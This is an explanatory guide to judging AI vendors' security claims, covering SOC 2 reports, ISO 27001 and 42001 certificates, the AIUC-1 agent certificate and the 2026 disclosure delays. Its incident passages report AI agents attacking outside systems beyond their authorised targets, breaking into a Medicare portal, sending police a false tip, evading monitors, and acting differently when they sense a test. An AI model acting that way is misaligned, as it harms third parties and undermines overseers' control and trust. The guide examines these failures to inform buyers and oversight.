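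State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026) objects that OpenAI wrote the framework, set the threshold, ran the tests and announced the result, which no buyer would accept for a SOC 2 report. This is a fair description of the rating, but an outside firm also tested the model. Irregular, whose practice target OpenAI's model had confused with a real website, worked with OpenAI to run Astra on 226 hacking challenges against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra solved none of the hardest group and did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

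So the outside test had milder results than the developer's own, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because their targets and methods differed. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI let Astra use source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Astra took 29 hours to break the browser, and another 12 to adapt the attack when investigators noticed that the tested version lacked some protections. An auditor with a few days and one connection might well have missed this.

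#### Whether an admission deserves more belief

Few developers would announce a serious weakness that they did not have. Courts often reason similarly, giving extra weight to a statement that hurts the person making it, because people rarely invent such things.

OpenAI's Critical rating is only partly an admission of this kind. Because of it, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and warned customers that the extra safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. But the rating is also good advertising, because it tells security teams that Astra is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which they may want to do with their own. At launch, OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidise access for defenders. I would therefore trust the rating more than a boast, but less than an admission with no marketing value.

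OpenAI admits weaknesses more plainly in its launch documents. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. This admission seems unlikely to win customers. Six days after the launch, OpenAI also updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its long technical description of the model, to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

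Outside testing gave less support to the flattering claims. OpenAI's launch announcement reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test and that Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a different test, giving Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world with internet access seemingly left open. According to Gooding, Astra attacked simulated outside projects in 60 of 499 attempts, or 12%. AISI found that it did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI described the independent findings in its system card but not in the announcement, so a buyer who read only the announcement saw only the more favourable result.

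AISI's result also depended heavily on one instruction. When the researchers explicitly prohibited internet access, attacks fell to 2 in 500, or 0.4%. The payroll company could likewise tell its agent which systems are off limits, as well as what to do. It should still restrict the agent's login, because a 0.4% rate could still mean some attacks across a large number of emails.

Outside tests of this sort also have weaknesses. Astra often recognised that AISI's environment might be simulated, so it may behave differently in real work. Apollo Research, another outside tester, had three days with the model and found that it voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

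### How long developers took to tell the people affected

A developer usually decides when to disclose an incident that nobody else has noticed. Several incidents in 2026 have dates precise enough to measure the delay.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients'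 records.

The email came 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI had no record of the incident for about the first 54 days, then knew about it for the other 29 before the agency did. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of press coverage. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

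Anthropic took about as long in a smaller case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and perform tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

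The third case below comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during hacking tests because a testing environment that should have been sealed was connected to the internet.

| Incident | Event | Developer notified those affected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | 10 September | 83 days |
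| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April at the earliest | 27 July | Up to about 117 days |

In the third case, most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incidents. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and sent notices three days after that, though it could not at first reach one of the organisations.

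If the payroll company's contract requires the supplier to report a breach "within 72 hours", that period usually starts when the supplier becomes aware of the breach. In the Medicare case, such a clause would have removed most of the last 29 days and none of the first 54. To shorten the time before the supplier becomes aware, a buyer would have to ask how the developer looks for incidents, how often, and who is alerted. The word "aware" also needs attention, because a supplier could argue that it isn't aware until its investigation ends.

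### What developers found that outsiders had missed

These delays count against self-assessment, but the same incidents are also the best argument for it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and published the results within a week of starting the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that followed, after which the count stood at four.

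An outside auditor working by sample would probably have found nothing. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If an auditor had picked 1,000 runs at random and read every one perfectly, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 4%.

With 10,000 runs, the chance would still have been about 35%. For events this rare, a full search by the developer works better than a small sample by an outsider. The outsider might do better to test the developer's search, for instance by planting a few fake break-ins among the records and checking whether the developer's staff find them.

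Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, draw the opposite lesson. They argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to report them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them or required their disclosure. Freedman runs an organisation that promotes independent verification, but their reasoning is sound. The published incidents are a minimum, and nobody outside the companies can say how many more there were.

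The order of events gives limited support to both self-assessment and outside checks. Hugging Face's own security team noticed suspicious activity during the July break-in by OpenAI's models, and OpenAI says it noticed too. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic began its search two days later in response. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents had been in its records since April. Anthropic could have found the incidents earlier, but it seems to have needed an outside event to prompt a search.

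Anthropic kept its basic account of the break-ins but later abandoned its more comfortable interpretation of them. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to do what their developers intend. In a later assessment, it called the models' actions misaligned, partly because Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real. Anthropic corrected itself, but a buyer reading in July had only the first interpretation. Outsiders may therefore add more by judging what the evidence means than by finding it.

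Outside testers can cause incidents too. Irregular's misconfigured environment exposed real websites to both companies' models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes another case. In late July, AISI let several developers' agents use the internet during a hacking exercise, and in 19 of 122 attempts they took unsanctioned action on it, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes. AISI noticed after three days, when its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI six days later. AISI detected its incident much faster than the developers detected theirs, though it was watching 122 attempts and OpenAI had billions of runs to search.

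### Whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches

Finding gaps is only useful if someone then fixes them, so a buyer would also want to know whether companies that pass outside checks lose less data. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that companies take basic precautions such as firewalls and software updates. For the ordinary certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's machines. The British government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance than those without it.

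A comparison of this kind can't by itself show that the certificate prevented the claims, because careful companies are more likely to seek one. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful companies have a 2% chance of a breach each year and careless ones 10%, and that certification changes neither. If 80% of certified companies are careful, their breach rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If only 30% of uncertified companies are careful, theirs is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%. Certified companies would still have less than half the breach rate of uncertified ones.

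The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Only breaches that a company notices can be counted, and certified companies may be better at noticing them. If they detect 90% of their breaches and the others detect 40%, the recorded rates become 3.2% and 3.0%, and certification looks slightly harmful. Insurance claims avoid some of this bias because a company has money at stake, but they leave out companies without insurance and losses too small to claim.

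ISO 27001 is even harder to study. Large companies with a lot of valuable data have more reason to get certified, and criminals have more reason to attack them. The certificate may also cover only one product or office, while public records of breaches usually name the whole company. A simple comparison could therefore find more breaches among certified companies even if the standard worked well. A better study would follow the same companies before and after certification, alongside similar companies that got certified later. An even better one would offer free inspections to a random half of a group of willing companies and count the breaches in both halves.

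The payroll company doesn't need to know whether certification causes better security, as long as certification predicts it. In the first example above, choosing a certified supplier cuts the risk from 7.6% to 3.6%, even though the certificate has no effect on security. But that benefit depends on which suppliers get certified. If large customers start to demand the certificate, and so many careless suppliers get it that only half of certified suppliers are careful, the risk with a certified supplier rises to 6%.

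## How SOC 2 examinations and ISO certification work

AI developers mostly offer business customers a SOC 2 report and certificates for two ISO standards, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI. The developer decides much of what the auditors examine, so a clean result can tell a buyer less than it seems to.

### From management's description to the auditor's opinion

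The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for American accountants, writes the rules for SOC 2, and only independent, licensed accounting firms may sign the reports. The firms use security specialists for much of the testing. The accountants check what managers claim about their own company, using a method they developed for financial accounts.

A company's managers first decide what a SOC 2 examination will cover. The current criteria are in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023), under which an auditor can examine a whole company or part of it, such as a subsidiary or division. Managers also choose which of the five categories in that title to include. Nearly every report includes security. According to the audit firm Schellman, processing integrity, which concerns whether a system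 handles data completely and correctly, is one of the rarest because it mostly matters to companies that process transactions, such as payroll providers. Schellman adds that this category suits AI systems well, since it would cover how a company catches answers its AI makes up.

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers every category except processing integrity. The payroll company could use that report as evidence about who can see its pay records, but not about whether the service handles them correctly.

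Managers then write a description of the system, covering what the service does, the people, software and data it involves, what the company promises customers, and the controls it uses to keep those promises. A control is any routine or setting that reduces a risk, such as a monthly check on who can open the customer database. The description is usually the longest part that managers write. In Bright Defense's template, *SOC 2 Type 2 Report for XYZ Company* (2026), it fills 22 pages, while the auditor's report fills four. In a separate statement called the assertion, managers declare that the description is accurate and that their controls meet the criteria.

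The criteria set broad outcomes, such as requiring a company to give people access according to their role and remove it when they no longer need it. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) notes that the criteria do not define the controls, so each company designs its own. An older edition of the criteria, AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), explains that working controls should give "reasonable assurance" that the company achieves its objectives, which are largely its own promises. If one developer promises to delete data within 30 days and another within 180, the auditor tests each against its own deadline. Both can get clean reports, so a buyer has to read the promises as well as the auditor's opinion.

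The auditor tests the controls by questioning staff, watching them work, inspecting records and sometimes repeating a check independently. Questioning alone is not enough, because the auditor would then be relying on the company's own account, as in a self-assessment. The auditor may need to check a software setting only once. For tasks that people repeat, the auditor checks a sample of the occasions and records each failure as an exception.

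Finally, the auditor signs an opinion. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), the opinion deals separately with whether the description is fair, whether the controls are well designed and whether they worked. An "unqualified" opinion, the best result, means that all three are true in every important respect. A "qualified" opinion means that they are true except for a problem that the auditor describes. An "adverse" opinion means that the problems are too widespread for a qualified opinion. An auditor who can't get enough evidence to judge may "disclaim" an opinion. AICPA's guide for auditors includes a model report for this case, *Illustrative Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination*.

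In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the company's description of its system and the design of its controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 1 auditor could confirm that a company has a sensible procedure for monthly access checks, but not that anyone carried out the March check. Young companies often start with a Type 1 because they can get it sooner. A buyer could reasonably accept one from a supplier with a short history if the supplier commits to a Type 2 within the year.

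Accounting firms also undergo peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a selection of their engagements. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA staff planned, starting in June 2026, to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the reviewers early.

### Reading an invented report

Suppose the payroll company is considering an AI email agent from Larch, an invented developer. Larch's SOC 2 Type 2 report covers 1 January to 30 June 2026 and excludes the cloud company that hosts Larch's computers. The auditor signed the report in mid-August with an unqualified opinion. Larch launched the agent in September, and the payroll company's security officer opens the report in early December.

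The officer can conclude from the report that an outside firm tested Larch's controls over its older products in the first half of 2026 and found that they mostly worked. The report does not support the conclusion that the agent is secure, though a hurried reader might draw it.

#### Three exceptions in 25

Larch has 40 internal systems that hold customer data. Each month a manager is supposed to review the list of people who can open each system and remove anyone who no longer needs access. That makes 240 reviews in six months. The auditor picked 25 of them and found three exceptions: managers did two reviews more than a month late, and Larch had no record of the third.

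Three failures in 25 is 12%, which would mean about 29 failed reviews out of 240. But 25 is a small sample, so the usual 95% range is wide, from roughly 6 failed reviews (2.5%) to roughly 75 (31%). If the true failure rate were 31%, the chance of finding three failures or fewer would be about 2.5%. If the true rate were only 2.5%, the chance of finding three or more would be about the same. The officer can be fairly sure that Larch's managers skip or delay some reviews, but can't tell whether they do so occasionally or often.

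A clean sample would have left some doubt too. If one review in 20 fails, the chance that an auditor sees no failure in a sample of 25 is

0.95^25 ≈ 28%.

A rival whose report lists no exceptions on the same test is probably better at access reviews than Larch, but it may not be perfect. Rejecting Larch on this alone would be a mistake, because an auditor who reports exceptions has at least looked hard enough to find them.

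Larch got an unqualified opinion despite three exceptions because auditors judge whether a company met each criterion overall, and another control can make up for a weak one. Larch's personnel software cuts off employees' access on the day they leave. The auditor tested it, found no failures, and decided that this was enough.

The officer doesn't have to agree, because the software catches people who leave Larch but not people who move to another team and keep access they no longer need. The late reviews should have caught those people. The officer could ask Larch how many employees changed teams in those six months and when each of them lost their old access.

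#### The cloud host and the customer's share

Leaving out a subcontractor is common, and auditors call it the carve-out method. The AICPA's guide also has a model for this situation, *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*. Larch's managers list the controls they assume the cloud host operates, such as guarding the building and destroying old disks. Larch's auditor did not test those controls at the host. The officer should therefore get the host's own SOC 2 report, check that its period overlaps with Larch's, and look for the controls Larch assumes.

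The alternative is the inclusive method, in which the auditor also tests the subcontractor. The subcontractor has to provide its own description and assertion, and a large cloud company has little reason to do that for one customer's audit.

Larch also leaves some controls to its customers, and its report lists them. Customers have to close the accounts of former employees, protect their access keys and turn on two-step login. If the payroll company forgets to close an account and a former employee uses it to download salaries, every control at Larch may still have worked properly. The list is easy to skip, but it may be the most useful page for the officer, who can act on it immediately.

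#### After 30 June

By early December, the evidence in Larch's report is between five and eleven months old. The auditor considered some events that happened after the period ended but before signing the report, as AICPA's guide describes in a section on subsequent events. Nobody has examined the time since August. Larch can send a "bridge letter" with the report, but this is a self-assessment in which its managers state that nothing important has changed since June.

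The audit leaves a bigger gap around the agent. Some of the controls the auditor tested probably protect it, if the same employees run it through the same login system. But the auditor did not test how Larch limits which pay records the agent can open, or whether Larch logs the agent's actions. The officer could ask Larch which of the tested controls apply to the agent and when an auditor will test the agent's other controls.

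Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, describes a Type 2 report as confirmation that "specific, scoped controls operated effectively during a defined observation window". Chio runs a company that sells software for reviewing suppliers and so has a commercial interest in calling SOC 2 broken, but the description is fair. Larch's report would be good evidence for a customer who bought its chat product in July.

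### How a company gets an ISO certificate

ISO, the international standards body, writes ISO/IEC 27001 but does not certify anyone. Separate firms called certification bodies do that by examining a company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines the company uses to find its security risks, decide what to do about them and check whether those measures worked.

If Larch wants a certificate, its managers define which products and offices the management system covers, list the risks and choose controls to deal with them. They then write a statement of applicability, which covers the 93 controls listed in an annex to the 2022 edition of ISO 27001. In it they must record which controls the company needs, whether it has put them in place, and why it left out the others. Larch might leave out the control on outsourced software development because its own staff write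 all its code. If Larch later hires a contractor to build part of the agent, that reason no longer holds, and Larch should update the statement.

The certification body audits Larch in two stages. In stage one, the auditor mostly reads documents to see whether Larch is ready. If Larch has never carried out an internal audit, which the standard requires, the auditor will tell it to do one before stage two. In stage two, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether Larch follows its own system. The auditor records failures as "nonconformities", and Larch has to fix any major ones before it can get the certificate. For a minor one, such as a few late access reviews, Larch usually needs an acceptable plan to fix the cause. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.

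The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers part of the system, and carry out a fuller audit before the certificate expires. If Larch got its certificate in March 2026, it would expect surveillance audits by early 2027 and early 2028 and need to renew by March 2029. The certification body can suspend or withdraw a certificate before it expires, so a buyer should check that it is still valid.

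A buyer learns less from an ISO certificate than from a SOC 2 report. The certificate lists the standard, the scope and the dates, usually in a page or two, but no tests or failures. An officer who saw only Larch's certificate would not learn about the late access reviews. An advantage of certification is that auditors return every year to check whether the company has dealt with earlier problems.

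#### Who checks the certification body

Accreditation helps buyers tell serious certification bodies from the rest, since anyone can print a certificate with "ISO 27001" on it. For example, Schellman certified Anthropic for ISO 42001, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditation body, accredited Schellman, according to Anthropic's announcement of the certificate (Anthropic, 2025). Accreditation bodies also review one another under an international agreement, so that companies in one country can rely on certificates from another.

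The accreditation body examines how Schellman works, partly by watching some of its audits, but it doesn't repeat Schellman's audit of Anthropic. If Schellman's auditor overlooked a problem at Anthropic, the accreditation body would probably not find it.

### Why ISO 42001 does not certify a model

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The company decides who is responsible for AI risks, assesses how its systems could harm people, chooses controls and reviews the results. The standard has its own annex of controls, covering subjects such as recording where training data came from, testing systems before release and monitoring them afterwards. It also requires its own statement of applicability. The two-stage audit, yearly surveillance and three-year certificate work in much the same way.

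The standard sets no pass mark for a model. Suppose two developers sell email agents. One allows its agent to follow hidden instructions in at most one in 1,000 hostile test emails, and the other allows one in 20. Both run the tests, record the results, report them to managers and fix the agent when it misses the target. Both could get a certificate, though an auditor might ask the second developer to justify its limit. If the payroll company received 20 hostile emails a month and the agents did as well in real use as in testing, the first agent would obey a hidden instruction about once every four years and the second about once a month.

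Manufacturers have had certificates of this kind for decades under ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. An ISO 9001 certificate shows that a toaster factory has a system for catching faulty toasters, but it does not certify the toasters themselves. International rules for certification bodies bar the factory from putting the certifier's mark on its toasters, because shoppers might think the toasters had been certified.

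In its announcement, Anthropic describes its ISO 42001 certificate as independent validation that it has a framework to identify, assess and reduce risks. It lists rigorous testing as part of the framework but gives no test results. The announcement's title, "Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI", is less exact and could leave a reader thinking that an outsider had found Anthropic's AI responsible. Anthropic has released several new models since January 2025, and the certifier did not have to approve any of them before release.

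Both OpenAI and Anthropic now hold ISO 42001 certification, and in 2026 models from both companies broke into outsiders' systems. The break-ins don't prove that the certificates were wrong. The standard requires a company to investigate such failures and remove their causes, and a surveillance auditor can ask to see what it did. For example, Anthropic found that a test environment was connected to the internet. An auditor could check a few months later whether Anthropic had changed how it sets up all its test environments, and a buyer could ask Anthropic whether its auditors have done so.

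### What the developers hold

The table shows what developers list on their own pages. ISO/IEC 27701 is a standard for managing personal data.

| Developer | Products | Reports and certificates | Period or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API Platform, Codex, and ChatGPT Enterprise, for Education, for Healthcare and for Teachers | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 27701 | SOC 2: 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 |
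| OpenAI | ChatGPT Business and Presence | Two of those three | Listed 28 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | ISO 42001 | No dates on the page |
| Anthropic | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 | ISO 42001 announced January 2025; no SOC 2 period on the page |
| Cursor | AI coding tool | SOC 2, two ISO certificates, AIUC-1 (a newer certificate for AI agents) | Listed by August 2026 |

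Google sells its Gemini models to businesses mainly through Google Cloud and Google Workspace. Each has its own certificates and list of covered services, so a buyer has to check whether the particular Gemini product is on the relevant list.

The details of OpenAI's products come from its *Product compliance status* (2026). Presence, OpenAI's managed platform for voice and chat agents, is perhaps the closest product on the list to what the payroll company wants. It is also one of only two business products on the list without ticks for all three frameworks. The company's officer should check which framework is missing before relying on any of them.

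OpenAI's pages differ on which products its ISO 27001 certification covers. The product list shows six products under all three frameworks, including Codex and ChatGPT for Healthcare, but the *Security & privacy* page lists only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu under ISO 27001. One of the pages may be out of date. The certificate would settle which products are covered, and the statement of applicability, which OpenAI lists on its Trust Portal, would show which controls apply.

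OpenAI's previous SOC 2 report covered January to June 2025, and its latest starts on 1 July 2025, so there is no gap between them. A company could hide a bad quarter by leaving a gap between reports, but a buyer can spot one in a few seconds by comparing the dates.

Some credentials cover only part of a product. OpenAI complies with PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, for the components of ChatGPT that help shoppers pay merchants. This compliance does not cover card numbers that a customer pastes into an ordinary chat.

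### What usually falls outside the scope

The list OpenAI publishes consists of products that customers can buy. It doesn't mention the computers OpenAI trains its models on, the model weights, or the unreleased models its staff use. OpenAI's auditors may have looked at some of these, but a buyer should assume they didn't look at any that the system description leaves out.

The rules allow a developer to ask for a SOC 2 examination of its whole company, and the criteria on access would apply to model weights as well as to customer files. But companies pay for SOC 2 reports to satisfy customers, who mostly ask about their own data. A wider examination would cost more and give the auditor more chances to find exceptions.

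The servers that answer customers' requests hold copies of the model weights, so controls that keep intruders away from customer data on those servers may also give the weights some protection. Researchers use other copies on the training computers, and an auditor who examines only the products has no reason to test who can access those copies.

For the payroll company, the developer's training computers matter less than its own customers' data, provided the developer keeps its promise not to train on that data. They matter more if the same employee logins work on both the training computers and the product systems, because an intruder who gets into the first could then move on to the second. The buyer can ask the developer how it separates the two.

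OpenAI's 2026 incidents show how much scope matters. The API Platform is in scope, and the February audit-log failure falls within the latest SOC 2 period, so a buyer can reasonably look for it in the report. It would appear as an exception only if OpenAI had listed a relevant control and the auditor's test had detected the failure. The AICPA's criteria for the system description also require managers to disclose serious incidents caused by failed controls, but managers judge which ones are serious.

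The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal on 19 June also happened within the period, eleven days before it ended. The agent responsible was not working for a customer, and OpenAI found the incident while reviewing its own training and test runs. The list of products doesn't include those runs, so the SOC 2 report probably leaves the incident out. The break-in at Hugging Face came to light in July, which would be too late for the report, and it is probably outside the report's scope too. A buyer could therefore read a clean SOC 2 report on OpenAI's products without learning about either break-in.

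Even when an AI agent is in scope, an audit of the developer's controls doesn't establish that the agent will behave safely. An auditor can test whether the developer records everything the agent does and whether an engineer approved each change to its software. Those controls can all work while the agent reads a hostile email and sends someone's salary to a stranger. The British testers who measured how often OpenAI's Astra attacked outside projects found a rate of 12%, but a SOC 2 report has no natural place for a measure of behaviour like this.

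A developer could turn part of the problem into something an auditor can test. For example, it might promise that the agent can't change a bank account number without a person's approval, and enforce this in software. The auditor could then try to make the change without approval. This control would not make the model better at spotting hostile emails, but it would limit the damage when it misses one. The payroll company would probably get more from one control like this than from a general statement that the agent is safe.

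### AI in the SOC 2 criteria

The current SOC 2 criteria contain no separate requirements for AI, but auditors can fit some AI risks into them. *AI controls for SOC 2 reports*, by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, explains how companies can include AI-specific risks in the existing framework, for instance when they assess their risks. How fully the auditor examines these risks then depends on the company's own risk assessment and on how much the auditor knows about AI.

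AICPA has begun to change this. In October 2026 it published draft criteria that include new "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (slipping harmful material into the data a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management, and risks from automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). In November it also asked for comments on new criteria for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). That draft could matter as much to buyers, since the description shows them what the auditor looked at.

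Points of focus describe things a company might do to meet a criterion, and Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every one. A developer could therefore get an unqualified opinion under the new rules without a control for every AI point, if the auditor agreed that it met the criterion another way.

Points of focus may still change what companies do. AICPA revised them in 2022 without changing the criteria, but EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned companies that they might need to change their controls and disclosures to comply. If an auditor's checklist includes prompt manipulation, the auditor will at least ask about it, and a developer with no answer will have to explain why.

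The subjects that Umesh lists, especially prompt manipulation, would help the payroll company with its agent. The list includes neither theft of model weights nor agents that break into other people's systems. Developers would still decide whether to put their training computers and unreleased models in scope, so the new criteria may do little about the gaps that OpenAI's incidents exposed.

AICPA is taking comments on the new criteria until 15 January 2027, and they would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. If OpenAI keeps its July-to-June cycle and switches only when required, its first report under the new criteria would cover the year to June 2029. AICPA would allow companies to switch early, and a buyer could ask for that in a contract.

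Developers could also add AI criteria to a SOC 2 report now, because an auditor can test a company against another organisation's list within the same report. The Cloud Security Alliance's illustrative report does this with the Alliance's own controls for cloud services. AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are piloting a separate certification designed specifically for AI, which the Journal of Accountancy expects to launch fully in early 2027.

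## Audits designed for AI systems and the companies that build them

A SOC 2 or ISO auditor would not normally send Larch's email agent a thousand hostile emails and count how many it obeyed. AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that several companies already hold, addresses this gap. SOC 2 and ISO auditors also would not usually visit the computers where a developer trains its models. Frontier AI auditing would address that gap by examining the whole developer, but it is still largely a proposal.

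### AIUC-1, a certificate for one agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures AI agents, launched AIUC-1, a standard for these agents, in 2025. Schellman says that people from Anthropic founded the company and that it developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that agents need their own standard because they can finish a task without a person checking the steps and some of their actions are hard to reverse. For example, if the payroll company's agent emails an employee's salary details to a stranger, the company can't undo the disclosure.

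The standard has more than 50 controls in six groups: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the controls correspond to threats in two public catalogues of attacks on AI systems. These threats include prompt injection and agents taking unauthorised actions.

If Larch wanted a certificate, it would first choose an agent to submit. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so Larch would also decide which tools and data connections count as part of it. Larch would then select an auditor to review its policies and records, which BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes as an audit of governance, processes and operational controls. AIUC would attack the agent itself and issue the certificate. The whole process takes four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin,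 which sells a customer-service agent and holds the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC retests the agent at least every three months.

AIUC also decides which firms may audit against its standard, whereas an outside accreditation body does this for ISO certificates. Schellman was the first firm AIUC accredited. Sensiba, another audit firm, has provisional accreditation. The accreditation process includes a witness audit, in which an observer watches the firm at work.

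#### What the attack tests can show

AIUC's tests use thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). The number for a single agent can be lower; the accounting firm KPMG reports more than 900 tests of its certified tool.

Suppose Larch's agent resists all of 1,000 hostile test emails. This is a good result, but the agent could still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate were three in 1,000, the chance of a perfect score would be

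0.997^1,000 ≈ 5%.

A failure rate much higher than three in 1,000 is therefore unlikely. Even at that rate, a payroll company that receives 20 hostile emails a month would suffer one successful attack about every 17 months. This is far better than the careless agent in the ISO 42001 example, which obeyed one hidden instruction a month.

However, the calculation is valid only if real attacks resemble the tests, and attackers have good reason to make theirs different. An attacker whose email fails can reword it and try again. A fixed set of tests also gets easier to pass once developers know roughly what is in it. New tests every quarter help with this. A buyer should ask Larch how many scenarios in the latest round were new, as well as how many the agent passed.

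Some of the 50 controls don't involve attacking the agent. Zeltser points out that a supplier can meet some of the safety and society controls with documents alone, because they depend on judgement. A supplier could satisfy such a control with a sensible written policy even if the agent sometimes didn't follow it.

#### Who has a certificate

The certificate holders are mostly companies that sell or use agents for a particular kind of work. Ada, which makes customer-service agents, has been on the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry since July 2025. Fieldguide, whose agents help accountants with audits, got its certificate in May 2026. BlackLine, which makes finance software, followed in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). KPMG's announcement also names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

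KPMG's own certificate covers only one of the AI tools the firm uses, aIQ Capture, which interviews staff by voice and summarises what they know. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not remove risk.

Certificates can also rest on different versions of the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025) refers to version 1.0, but AIUC has since revised the standard every quarter. A consortium of security executives helps to shape it, and KPMG put the membership at more than 250 in August 2026, up from about 60 in Schellman's earlier announcement. Frequent revision suits a field where new attacks appear every month, but it means that two suppliers with the same certificate may have met different requirements, so the buyer needs to ask for the version number.

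According to the Cloud Security Alliance, companies that hold AIUC-1 can now show a "trustmark" on their registry page. The registry also accepts self-assessments, such as the one OpenAI lists. A page therefore needs careful reading, because it could show a trustmark for an agent that outsiders attacked in testing alongside the company's own answers to all the other questions.

#### The agent and the model inside it

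An agent consists of a model and the software around it, including the standing instructions the model receives, the tools it can use, and filters that block some inputs and outputs. AIUC tests the model and software together, so its certificate applies only to one product as its maker set it up. A buyer can't assume the result holds for another agent that uses the same model, which might have weaker filters or a login to more sensitive records.

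The certificate also leaves out much of what happened before the model reached the product. If Larch rents its model from a larger developer, AIUC's tests can't establish what data the developer used to train the model or how well it guards the weights. The tests don't show whether the model would be safe without Larch's filters either. Larch's customers would still need the larger developer's SOC 2 report to learn who can read their prompts.

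Suppose Larch passes a retest on 1 November and switches to a newer model the next day. The new model may resist hostile emails better, but nobody has tested it in this agent, and the next retest could be three months away. A contract could require Larch to tell customers before it changes the model and to repeat the attack tests when it does. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the model versions, tools and data flows that the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

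#### The AICPA's joint offering

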